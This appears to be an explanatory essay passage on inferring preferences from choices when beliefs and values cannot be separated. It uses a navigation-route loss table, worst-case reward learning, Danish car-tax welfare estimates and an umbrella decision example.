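Sometimes we have to act before we can tell the accounts apart. Suppose a navigation app has to choose a route for the driver who usually takes the road with the view. The bridge is always open, but her choices don't reveal whether she knows this and likes the view, or wrongly thinks the bridge might be closed and doesn't care about the view. A third route, along the coast, takes 14 minutes and has half the view. The table shows how much worse each route is for her than the best one, with 1 unit worth 10 minutes of driving.

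| Route | View worth 2 units | View worth 1 unit | View worth nothing | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, 20 minutes | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bridge, 10 minutes | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coast, 14 minutes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Most reward-learning methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one, which here could send her 10 minutes out of her way. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead recommends the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the data, in this case the coast route.

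The developer can also use the size of that loss to judge whether the ambiguity matters. If a loss equivalent to 4 minutes is acceptable, the developer needs no more data. If it is too large, Lazzati and Metelli say the developer must collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. If the app only has to imitate the driver, there is no loss.

But this cautious method ignores how likely each account is, so it can choose a route that loses more on average. If the developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the driver doesn't care about the view and a 10 percent chance that it is worth 2 units to her, the bridge route loses only 0.1 units on average, while the coast route loses 0.4 for certain. Lazzati and Metelli chose the cautious rule because they assume that the developer knows which rewards are possible but not how probable each one is.

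The guarantee also covers only the rewards the developer has considered. If the developer assumes that the driver knows the bridge is open, only the first column remains, and the app will send her along the road and report no possible loss. At the other extreme, if we allow every combination of reward and planner that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, any of the three routes could be the worst one for her, so caution doesn't favor any of them.

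### Mistakes and preferences

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has changed it so little that past sales can't show what a lower tax would do. As Rawat and Rust explain, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

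The predictions about revenue and emissions require only a correct forecast of what people will buy and how much they will drive. The prediction that people will be better off also requires the estimated preferences to match what people really want. If some of those estimates reflect mistakes about running costs, drivers could do exactly what the model predicts and still be worse off than it implies.

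In the umbrella example, whether the walker makes a mistake can depend on which beliefs and values explain her choice. Suppose it actually rains on 30 percent of grey mornings, and the walker, who is indifferent, leaves the umbrella at home. If she has *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 10, she loses 3 units on average to avoid a burden of 1, so her mistake leaves her 2 units worse off. If she has *p* = 0.5 and *L* = 2, she loses only 0.6 units on average, and taking the umbrella would have been the mistake. Persuading her to carry it would help her in the first case and harm her in the second.

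Without separating belief from value, we can still say how much better off she *expects* to be after some changes. An umbrella half as heavy is worth half a unit to her in either case. But we can't tell from her choices alone how much better off she will actually be with an umbrella than without one. That depends on the true chance of rain multiplied by *L*, and we can infer only her own *p* multiplied by *L*.

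We can sometimes tell whether she is making a mistake without knowing its size. Let *q* be the true chance of rain. Since she is indifferent, *L* is 1/*p*, and taking the umbrella makes her better off on average by

$$qL - 1 = \frac{q}{p} - 1$$

This gain is positive whenever *q* is greater than *p*. If it rains on 60 percent of grey mornings, she gains 5 units in the first case and 0.2 in the second. An analyst who is sure that she underestimates the risk can therefore advise her to take the umbrella without knowing exactly what she believes or how much she minds getting wet. Similarly, Rambachan's result about letting an algorithm decide the most extreme bail cases holds however one weighs the two kinds of error.
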